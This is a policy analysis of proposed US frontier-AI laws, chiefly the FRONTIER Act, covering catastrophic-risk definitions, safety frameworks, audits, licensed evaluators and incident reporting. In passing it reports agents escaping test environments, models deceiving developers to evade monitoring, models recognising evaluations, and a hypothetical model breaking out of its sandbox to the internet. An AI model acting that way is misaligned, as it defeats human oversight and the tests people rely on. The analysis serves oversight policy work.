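Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar discussed a more demanding approach in September. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Three days later, it reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) that the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the talks stalled before the senators agreed on a bill.

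The senators also described the risks differently. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar referred more broadly to the greatest risks from AI models. Cantwell, who had commented on the legislation, also wanted tests for sophisticated cyberattacks. Cruz's wording leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control, the two risks with the strongest public evidence.

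American courts have long experience with reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote the idea as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, the comparison is with the reduction in expected loss.

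A duty of care can require more than any company in an industry currently does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though carrying them was not yet customary. A developer therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

Courts work out what reasonable care means through many cases, as they did for drivers after thousands of collisions. Hopefully, there will never be enough AI catastrophes for courts to do the same for developers. The commerce secretary's power to request proof in advance would therefore matter more than later lawsuits. The secretary would need published criteria for judging that proof. Without them, a developer could not tell before training a model whether its precautions were sufficient, and a secretary could demand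 more from a company the administration disliked.

### Standards written by an agency

Cantwell would give the task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls for measurable, enforceable standards on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and automated self-improvement. The standards would also address agents that escape from secure test environments, as happened in the summer. Open-source models would get specialized standards. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards.

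Twenty organizations asked Senate leaders for something similar on September 16, two days after Reuters reported on the secretary's proposed powers. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they urged Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories include Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, and Public Knowledge, which has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. The letter does not specify what the standards should require, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign.

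ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had proposed a more detailed design in August. Developers would keep writing their own frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks. Each framework would have to explain how the developer tests for a risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results require a response, and under what conditions development or deployment would stop. The risks include large-scale manipulation of the public and the automation of AI research, neither of which the FRONTIER Act names.

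The regulator would periodically raise the minimum standard, drawing on measures that developers had shown to work. It could approve a different way of achieving the same safety, but never a lower level of safety. This rule would stop developers from weakening their protections when competition intensifies. It would also make mistakes hard to undo, such as a costly requirement based on a test that later proved meaningless. A developer that demonstrates an expensive safeguard may also be legally required to keep it, although its competitors would have to adopt it too.

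Agency standards also take time to write, because they normally have to go through public comment. Khan notes that public comment limits the influence of the companies being regulated. However, the delay means that a standard naming a particular test could be outdated before it takes effect. An agency can reduce this risk by specifying a result instead. For example, it could require that a team of outside experts be unable to get weapons instructions from a model within a set number of hours.

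| Proposal | Who sets the standard | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Publish a framework and explain why the remaining risk is managed |
| Senate negotiators' duty of care | Congress in general terms, then officials and courts | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Meet federal standards before release |
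| Coalition letter | The government | Meet binding standards, not yet specified |
| ARI's blueprint | A regulator sets the minimum; the developer writes the framework | Follow a framework that meets the minimum |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, subject to Commerce Department requirements | Follow its framework; the largest developers also face a benefit-against-risk test |

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic

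Most safety duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on its definition of "catastrophic risk". In the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the risk must be foreseeable and material. The potential harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- provides help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
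- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from releasing it, so a developer must consider the risks of its internal tests and of someone stealing the model's weights.

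The bill excludes information that is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model, so developers do not have to guard textbook chemistry. But much of a model's value to a weapon maker could lie in selecting from published methods and correcting mistakes. If a model combines 40 public papers into one working procedure, its developer could argue that every fact was already public, and a regulator could reply that the procedure was not. The Commerce Department could settle whether the exclusion covers such a procedure in its rules on frameworks.

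Lawful federal government activity is also excluded, so developers need not assess the risks of lawful military uses of their models. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Property damage does not include a fall in share value. If a cyberattack shut down a payment company for a week and cut its market value by $5 billion, that drop would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The bill does not specify whether the company's lost sales would count.

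### What a framework must contain

Large developers would have one year after the act became law to publish a framework covering each of their frontier models. The framework must explain how the developer:

- uses widely accepted methods for reducing risk;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses each model against them;
- decides whether to release a model or use it internally;
- brings in outside assessors;
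- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- makes sure its staff follow the framework, and keeps it up to date.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

The list twice refers to "such mitigation", but no item requires the developer to explain which safeguards it will apply when a model crosses a threshold. California's law has such an item. The bill's general definition of a framework does mention reducing risk, so the omission may be a drafting error that Congress could fix in one line.

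The Commerce Department's role is a more important uncertainty. The new Under Secretary for AI Security must issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. These requirements could list only the topics a framework must cover, so that every developer must state a threshold for biological weapons but can choose what it is. Or they could set the threshold and the accompanying safeguards, which would bring the bill close to ARI's design. The text supports either reading. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would choose between them without deferring to the department, so Congress should state which one it means.

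### The report at release

Even the smallest frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must also give the results of any catastrophic risk assessments conducted under the developer's framework, and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must be machine-readable, which would help researchers compare models. A developer that makes a confidential release for security reasons can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

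Khan considers transparency requirements the easiest part of OpenAI's blueprint to put into practice, because companies and states have already produced templates. She warns that developers could hide almost anything by calling it a trade secret, and recommends that a regulator receive the full version. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the public report, but the developer must explain the omission and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

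The bill prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in these reports, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The prohibition does not cover the framework, but a developer that publishes a framework and doesn't follow it faces the same fine.

The reporting requirement is weaker for the smallest tier than it appears. Developers in that tier don't need a framework, and the report covers only assessments conducted under one. A laboratory that spends $12 billion on AI but has no revenue could therefore publish a report that lists its model's languages and release date and says nothing about catastrophic risk. Congress could close this gap by requiring every frontier developer to assess a model before releasing it. The report is also required only when a model is released, so a developer never has to publish one for a model it uses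 only internally.

### Weighing benefits against risk

The bill also requires licensed evaluators to judge whether very large developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

In a hypothetical case, a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. It would still pass if the chance of catastrophe were 19 percent, because the expected harm would be $19 billion.

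Now suppose that a safeguard costing $10 million would halve the risk.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of $100 billion in harm | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | None | $10 million |
| Benefit test | Passes | Passes |
| Reasonable care | Fails | Passes |

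The benefit test does not require the safeguard, because the model passes without it. The evaluator would not have to recommend it in the report either, since the bill requires only corrective actions "necessary to achieve" acceptable levels. A duty of reasonable care does require it, because spending $10 million prevents $500 million in expected harm.

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. If a second safeguard cost $600 million and halved the remaining risk, it would prevent only $250 million in expected harm, so neither test would require it.

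The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks, which is a respectable precedent for weighing the two in AI regulation. A rule that considered only risks would keep many useful medicines off the market. But the patient who takes a drug usually gets the benefit as well as the risk, and can refuse the drug. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have used the model or agreed to the risk, which is a good reason to require developers to adopt inexpensive safeguards even when a model's total benefits are very large.

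The bill also does not specify how to measure benefits. If competitors already sell a comparable model, the new one might provide only $800 million in benefits beyond what people could get without it. Measured this way, the model in the example fails the test, because its expected harm is $1 billion.

Failing the test has limited consequences. The bill's section on evaluators lets the government fine a developer for refusing an assessment or misreporting its response, but not for failing to reach acceptable levels. The evaluator must refer a failure to the Commerce Secretary if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could make the test binding and also require developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

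### Probabilities that nobody can estimate well

In practice, nobody could estimate the probability as precisely as the example's 1 percent suggests. Insurers can estimate the probability of a house fire because they have records of many fires, but no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the bill describes. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch* for mandatory government vetting of frontier models, but acknowledges that although the models' dangerous capabilities are real, their catastrophic effects are still theoretical. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

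Better experiments would only partly solve the problem. Even the 2025 laboratory trial with novices left a wide range of possible sizes for a model's effect. To turn that result into the probability of an attack, an evaluator would also have to guess how many people would attempt one, how many would obtain the materials and how many the police would stop.

Small differences in these guesses can decide the outcome. Suppose a model with $20 billion in benefits might help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. In recent years, the Department of Transportation has valued preventing a death at around $13 million when weighing safety rules, which would put the loss at about $13 trillion. The model passes if the chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm is $13 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 500, which raises the expected harm to $26 billion. No existing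 method can distinguish between these two probabilities, and the developer has a strong incentive to argue for the lower one.

A duty of reasonable care is less sensitive to such errors when the safeguard is cheap. In the earlier example, the $10 million safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 5,000, so people who put the risk at 0.1 percent and people who put it at 10 percent would agree that the developer should adopt it. They would disagree about a safeguard that cost $1 billion.

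With agency standards, regulators would not need to calculate a probability of harm for every model. A standard could require developers to have specified safeguards in place for any model that reaches a certain score on a test of biological skills. Officials would still have to judge how much danger that score represents, but they would do so once and in public, and the same threshold would apply to every developer. A duty of care could cover dangers the officials had not anticipated.

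### Many small harms

The catastrophic threshold leaves out harms that are large only in total. Suppose a model gives faulty tax advice that costs 10 million users $200 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the bill's threshold, but it does not come from a single incident or from any of the listed kinds of conduct. Or suppose criminals use a model to write personalized messages that defraud 100,000 people of $20,000 each. The total is again $2 billion, but people are directing the fraud and each theft is arguably a separate incident.

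If a model carried out the same fraud without human oversight, the case would depend on whether 100,000 thefts could count as a "single incident", a term the bill does not define. Congress could specify that harms count as one incident if they result from the same fault or the same model acting on its own.

The benefit test makes the omission worse because it counts benefits of every kind, down to a few minutes saved on an email, but only catastrophic risks. If the model with $20 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm also caused $22 billion in smaller harms, it would still pass even though it would leave the public $3 billion worse off.

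Khan calls this narrow focus both defensible and convenient for developers. The worst outcomes justify special attention, and a regulator can do its job better with fewer risks to assess. But a framework limited to catastrophes leaves the subjects of most AI regulation (privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm) to other laws. Some agencies responsible for those laws have stopped using their strongest tools, as the cases of hiring and credit show. Cantwell's framework at least includes protections for children, support for workers and human oversight of consequential AI as a separate principle.

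Congress could make the test fairer by requiring evaluators to subtract a model's known smaller harms from its benefits. The regulator for catastrophic risk would not need to take over consumer protection for this. Congress could also require developers to list those harms in the transparency report. This would cost developers little and give the FTC and bank regulators information they now have to seek one company at a time.

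## Checking compliance through audits and independent evaluators

A safety framework or federal standard does little good unless someone outside the company can find out whether the developer meets it. An outside reviewer can assess whether the developer followed its framework and whether following it fully would keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a framework requires engineers to confirm that a hacking test has no internet connection before it starts. An auditor can check compliance by comparing the list of tests with the records of those confirmations and interviewing a few engineers. An expert is needed to decide whether the requirement is adequate, which depends on whether one check is enough for a test that runs for 34 hours and how much harm the model could do if the check failed.

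The June discussion draft would have required a licensed evaluator to check both compliance and adequacy at every large developer twice a year, with the requirement expiring after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, separates the two jobs. Large developers need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers also need a licensed evaluator to judge adequacy, which reserves the scarcest experts for the companies that spend the most on AI.

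### The yearly audit

A large developer must hire an auditor within a year of the bill's enactment, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer if that is later. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience with experts in frontier-model safety, but does not need a license.

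The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and explains any important deviations. The report also assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to enforce it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. It is also inconsistent about whether the government receives unredacted reports. The audit provisions give the Commerce Department and the Attorney General only a redacted report, even on request, while the general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary for AI Security an unredacted copy. Congress should set a delivery date and apply the general rule to audit reports.

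A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so an honest audit can become evidence against the company that paid for it. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks. An auditor can easily establish that a company skipped a promised check, but almost no conduct would break a promise to take "appropriate precautions". Audits will be useful only if Commerce's minimum requirements make developers commit to specific promises.

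### The evaluator's cycle

The licensed evaluator examines the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only inside the company. It decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months, and each report starts a series of deadlines.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The evaluator sends its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time |
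| Day 14 | The developer tells the evaluator what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections |
| 7 days after that response, so day 21 at the latest | The evaluator gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| Day 30 | The developer files its framework, the main findings and the opinion with Commerce, and publishes a redacted report |

Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before the government sees them.

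Between regular reports, the evaluator must file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, a recommended correction is no longer enough, or the developer's earlier response is no longer accurate. If a developer promised in March to install a monitor and dropped the plan in May, the evaluator would have to report it. The developer then has seven days to respond and the evaluator another seven to give an opinion, and both documents must reach Commerce by day 21. However, the first seven days start when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, so the bill does not limit how long it may spend considering troubling information.

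The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether earlier findings are reproducible.

The first reports could be years away. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists the licensing rules among three sets due within 180 days, but the bill has no deadline for issuing a license. Very large developers get a year to hire an evaluator after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, Commerce finished its rules on time and the first license followed six months later, developers would have until mid-2029 to hire, and the first report might not arrive until the end of that year. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticizes the bill for using a single line in its definitions to create the office that must carry out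 these plans.

Licensing a single evaluator also starts the one-year period for every very large developer, even if that evaluator can take only one client. Commerce would be under pressure to license weak applicants so that the other developers could comply.

### Getting and losing a license

An applicant must submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it will recommend and check corrections, how it will keep up with new technology, and who will do the work. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that every part of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, meaning that their expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk.

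No honest applicant could meet this test if it were taken literally. Khan noted for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) that the methods for such audits do not exist yet. Congress could instead require applicants to use the best available methods and state what those methods cannot detect.

The Under Secretary must revoke a license if the evaluator's plan is misleading, its methods become obsolete or it loses its independence. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if models the evaluator verified fall short of acceptable levels, unless the evaluator shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer failed to make them. The rule gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems, which partly offsets the temptation to please a client. It may also encourage them to protect themselves with long lists of minor recommendations.

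The bill's bans on financial interests and result-based pay appear only in the section on yearly audits. The bill leaves licensed evaluators' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department's rules, although evaluators' judgments matter more than auditors' do. Congress could extend the bans to evaluators by adding one sentence.

### Access to the company

A very large developer must promptly give its evaluator access to the staff, systems and unredacted records reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may impose only narrow security restrictions, and the evaluator must describe any important limits in its report.

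This would be a large change from practice at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators then had only "black-box" access, meaning that they could send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely if ever saw its training data, its internal workings or even basic documentation. Some companies changed a model during an evaluation or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy. Companies often refused to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, even though such training could make later results meaningless.

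The public would see less than the evaluator. A developer may remove trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the published report. The last category could cover most of the report, which is about how the developer prevents risks. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but researchers and journalists cannot. They also cannot get the report from Commerce through a Freedom of Information Act request.

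METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic hired after its incidents, has tried a partial solution. According to Brundage and colleagues, it read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and then said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The bill could require every evaluator to do the same.

### Nearly complete immunity

The bill blocks almost all lawsuits by people harmed in a catastrophe against the evaluator that approved the model, if the evaluator held a license at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a standard borrowed from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the evaluator acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious risk. An evaluator that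 followed the bill's rules and Commerce's guidance is not liable at all.

The exception to evaluators' immunity does not cover property damage. If an evaluator knowingly approved worthless safeguards and the model then caused $5 billion in damage without injuring anyone, the victims could not sue the evaluator. But the immunity applies only to catastrophic risks, so it would not block a suit over a $100 million loss. The bill also prohibits evaluators from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but it fines only developers. A dishonest evaluator would lose its license and might face prosecution for lying to the government.

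Some protection from liability is justified because an evaluator with $20 million in yearly revenue could not pay a $10 billion judgment and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without a limit on liability, the most careful organizations might refuse the work. But the possibility of a lawsuit also makes professionals more careful, and accountants who audit public companies can be liable to investors for negligent work. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith auditors who follow best practices "while avoiding a liability gap". Congress could do this by capping an evaluator's liability for negligence at, say, ten times its yearly fee, with no cap for deliberate misconduct.

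### A small profession with limited methods

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier models. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Evaluators usually had at most a few weeks to test a model, and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes many months.

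These estimates draw on public information and the researchers' own experience. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing and, according to Capitol Releases, has praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions". An advocate of auditing has little reason to exaggerate the field's weakness, although a shortage helps the case for funding it.

The same paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, such as METR's review of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Level 2 requires access to more confidential information and covers the whole company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. Commerce could require each audit report to state its level,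 so that readers do not mistake a review of the company's own documents for an independent investigation.

Even unlimited access would not remove the basic weakness of testing, which is that an evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but cannot easily show that it never will. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each task. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent tests is

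(1 − p)^n

A model that misbehaves on a fraction p of tasks has about a 5 percent chance of passing n independent tests without misbehaving when p = 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, an evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 1 task in 1,000. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, that rate could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean tests, which is impractical when a single realistic exercise can last ten hours or more.

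The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it, but it makes results harder to interpret, including those of Anthropic's reruns, where newer models called their surroundings simulated before attacking.

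Evaluators can reduce this problem by examining what a model did in real work, where it has no test to recognize. Anthropic's search of its own activity records found incidents that nobody had been testing for. The bill's access rules would let an evaluator run or supervise such a search, including on models that the company uses only internally. This method finds misbehavior only after it has happened.

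Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from tests can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model, software or safeguards, so a six-month report may describe an outdated version. They recommend monitoring automatically for changes and stating explicitly the conditions under which each finding remains valid. The bill's supplementary reports fit this approach well, as long as the evaluator learns of changes promptly. Requiring developers to notify their evaluators of significant updates would help.

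For now, these limits make testing a better basis for requiring safeguards than for certifying safety. If an evaluator's attack succeeds, that is strong evidence that a safeguard needs work, but a failed attack may mean only that the evaluator ran out of time.

### Paying the examiner

Under the July bill, developers choose and pay their own evaluators. A developer that dislikes a finding can hire a different evaluator next time, and an evaluator with three clients would lose about a third of its income if one left.

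Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books, earned well under 1 percent of its roughly $9 billion in worldwide revenue from Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. But the fees mattered a great deal to the Houston office and the partners who handled the account, and the consulting meant that Andersen was partly auditing its own work. Congress restricted such combinations in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Inspectors have continued to find lax audits that follow procedure and risk missing larger problems.

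Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market, so the conflict does not explain every bad rating. AI evaluators would also use unproven methods and be paid by the companies they evaluate.

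Employees can catch some problems that a dependent or misled evaluator misses, if they can report them safely. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing employees certified much of the aircraft on the Federal Aviation Administration's behalf. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39 percent of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

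Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Anyone may confidentially report a critical safety incident to Commerce, but an engineer who knows their company hid test results from its evaluator may have no such incident to report. The June draft protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law related to AI, and Congress could restore that provision.

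### Assigning and inspecting evaluators

Trahan's November revisions would have the government assign evaluators to developers, though the details could change in the bill text. Assignment prevents a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator. But if the developer still negotiates the fee, it can punish a demanding evaluator by paying less.

The best evidence for assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly divided several hundred factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements rechecked. The assigned auditors were 80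 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their emissions.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment would achieve without independent pay and repeated measurements. Technicians can also measure chimney smoke much more reliably than anyone can measure the risk from a frontier model. Congress should therefore copy the whole arrangement as far as possible. It could fund a central pool with a levy of 0.1 percent on AI development spending. This would raise at least $3 million a year from each very large developer, which the bill defines as one spending at least $10 billion over three years. Commerce, which could order extra assessments, could have a second evaluator repeat a sample of the first one's work.

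Such a plan would probably meet resistance in the United States. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

The July bill's safeguard is a yearly report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs. The GAO would count the licensed evaluators, assess whether they can meet demand, look for threats to their independence and recommend changes, but it could not discipline anyone. Its first report is due a year after enactment, when the Commerce Department may have licensed few evaluators or none.

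Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect accounting firms. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Under Secretary could do much of this under the July bill, but only with enough expert staff to recognize poor work.

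### Testing by the government

Federal testers would not depend on developers for income, and those with security clearances could use classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three fiscal years and let it pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. That funding would average $100 million a year, in the same range as the British institute's.

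Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep pace with the industry, and that spreading the work across several organizations makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The British institute shows that a government can recruit testers, but the concern about politics is reasonable in the United States, where the Pentagon and the Commerce Department both took measures against Anthropic in 2026. Private and government testing also suit different jobs. Private evaluators could follow each company's operations through the year, while CAISI could test for classified risks and repeat some of the private evaluators' work.

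### Evaluators without licenses

The Next Web reported in October that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a license. This would avoid the long wait for Commerce to write rules and process applications. It would also prevent an administration from rewarding friendly evaluators with licenses or threatening to revoke the licenses of others. The FRONTIER Act itself lets unlicensed auditors do the yearly compliance check.

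The argument is weaker when the evaluator must judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. An accountant can catch another accountant's misreading of a record, but two AI experts can reach opposite conclusions from the same tests without either being clearly wrong. A developer free to hire any evaluator could choose the more lenient one. Revoking a license is also the July bill's main penalty for bad work, so a law that dropped licensing would need to expose evaluators to lawsuits or fines instead.

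Congress could keep the licensing requirement and avoid most of the delay by allowing provisional licenses. An organization with relevant experience and no financial ties to developers could start work within months, while Commerce reviewed its methods and had another evaluator repeat some of its tests. The provisional license would expire after perhaps two years unless the repeated tests confirmed the organization's results.

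## Reporting and investigating incidents

Regulators need prompt reports of incidents as well as periodic evaluations, because a licensed evaluator might report on a developer only twice a year, while a model can break into another company's systems in an afternoon. Three states have passed laws on incident reporting, as AEI notes, but no federal law requires a developer to report that a model has escaped from a test.

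Drafters of a reporting requirement must decide which events count, who must report them, how quickly and to whom, and what the recipient should then do. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is fairly detailed on all of these except the last.

### The four reportable events

The bill defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized copying or changing of them;
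- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Every frontier developer, even in the smallest tier, must report an incident to the Under Secretary for AI Security within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

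The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, so a developer that reports the most dangerous kind of incident to the police might not have to tell the Under Secretary. Congress should require both reports.

The list also omits some serious misuse. Suppose a user gets past a model's safeguards and obtains working instructions for making a dangerous virus. Nobody has touched the weights, the model has not escaped or deceived its developer, and nobody is ill yet, so the developer would not have to report it. The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have covered this case, because its definition included "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". But that wording could also have covered every time a user got a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. A narrower clause could require a report when a safeguard fails and the model gives someone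 substantial help with a weapon.

Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. It is due every three months, or on another schedule that the developer proposes and the Under Secretary accepts. The bill does not specify what the summary must contain.

A developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million a day. Hiding an incident for 200 days could cost $200 million, which is less than four days' revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. The bill's ban on false statements covers transparency reports but not incident reports, so the government would have to prosecute a developer for a false incident report under the general law against lying to federal agencies.

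Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public. The office could therefore decline to review a report from the security team of a company whose systems a model had broken into.

### A model escapes on a Monday

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased frontier model. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the model finds a flaw in its closed test environment, reaches the internet and reads public websites for an hour before the test ends, without harming anyone.

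The developer would probably have to report Monday's escape, although the bill does not define "loss of control". The bill's definition of an incident requires actual harm for one kind and increased catastrophic risk for another, but neither for loss of control. The developer must also state whether the incident involved internal use, which implies that incidents with unreleased models count. The developer could argue that it never lost control because its engineers could have shut the model down at any moment, but these provisions favor a broader reading.

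The answer is less certain if the developer left the test connected to the internet by mistake, as happened with Anthropic's models. A court might decide that the developer had failed to set a limit rather than lost control. Congress could settle both questions by defining loss of control as a model acting outside the environment or permissions its developer intended, whether or not anyone could have stopped it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*), and the definition would fit well there.

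Nobody at the company knows about the escape on Monday, so the 72 hours do not start then. Suppose an automated monitor flags unusual network traffic at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, and an engineer reads the logs at 10 a.m. on Thursday and sees where the model went. If the monitor often raises false alarms, the clock probably starts on Thursday and the report is due at 10 a.m. on Sunday. If the alert was clear enough by itself, the report is due at 2 p.m. on Saturday.

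If nobody reads the logs, the reporting period may never start, which gives companies a reason not to look. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, and under this rule it would still have had three days after that to report it. The revisions that Trahan summarized in November would extend the duty to incidents a developer should have known about. The developer would then have to explain why nobody followed up on Wednesday's alert. To make this workable, the Commerce Department could set a time limit for reviewing serious alerts.

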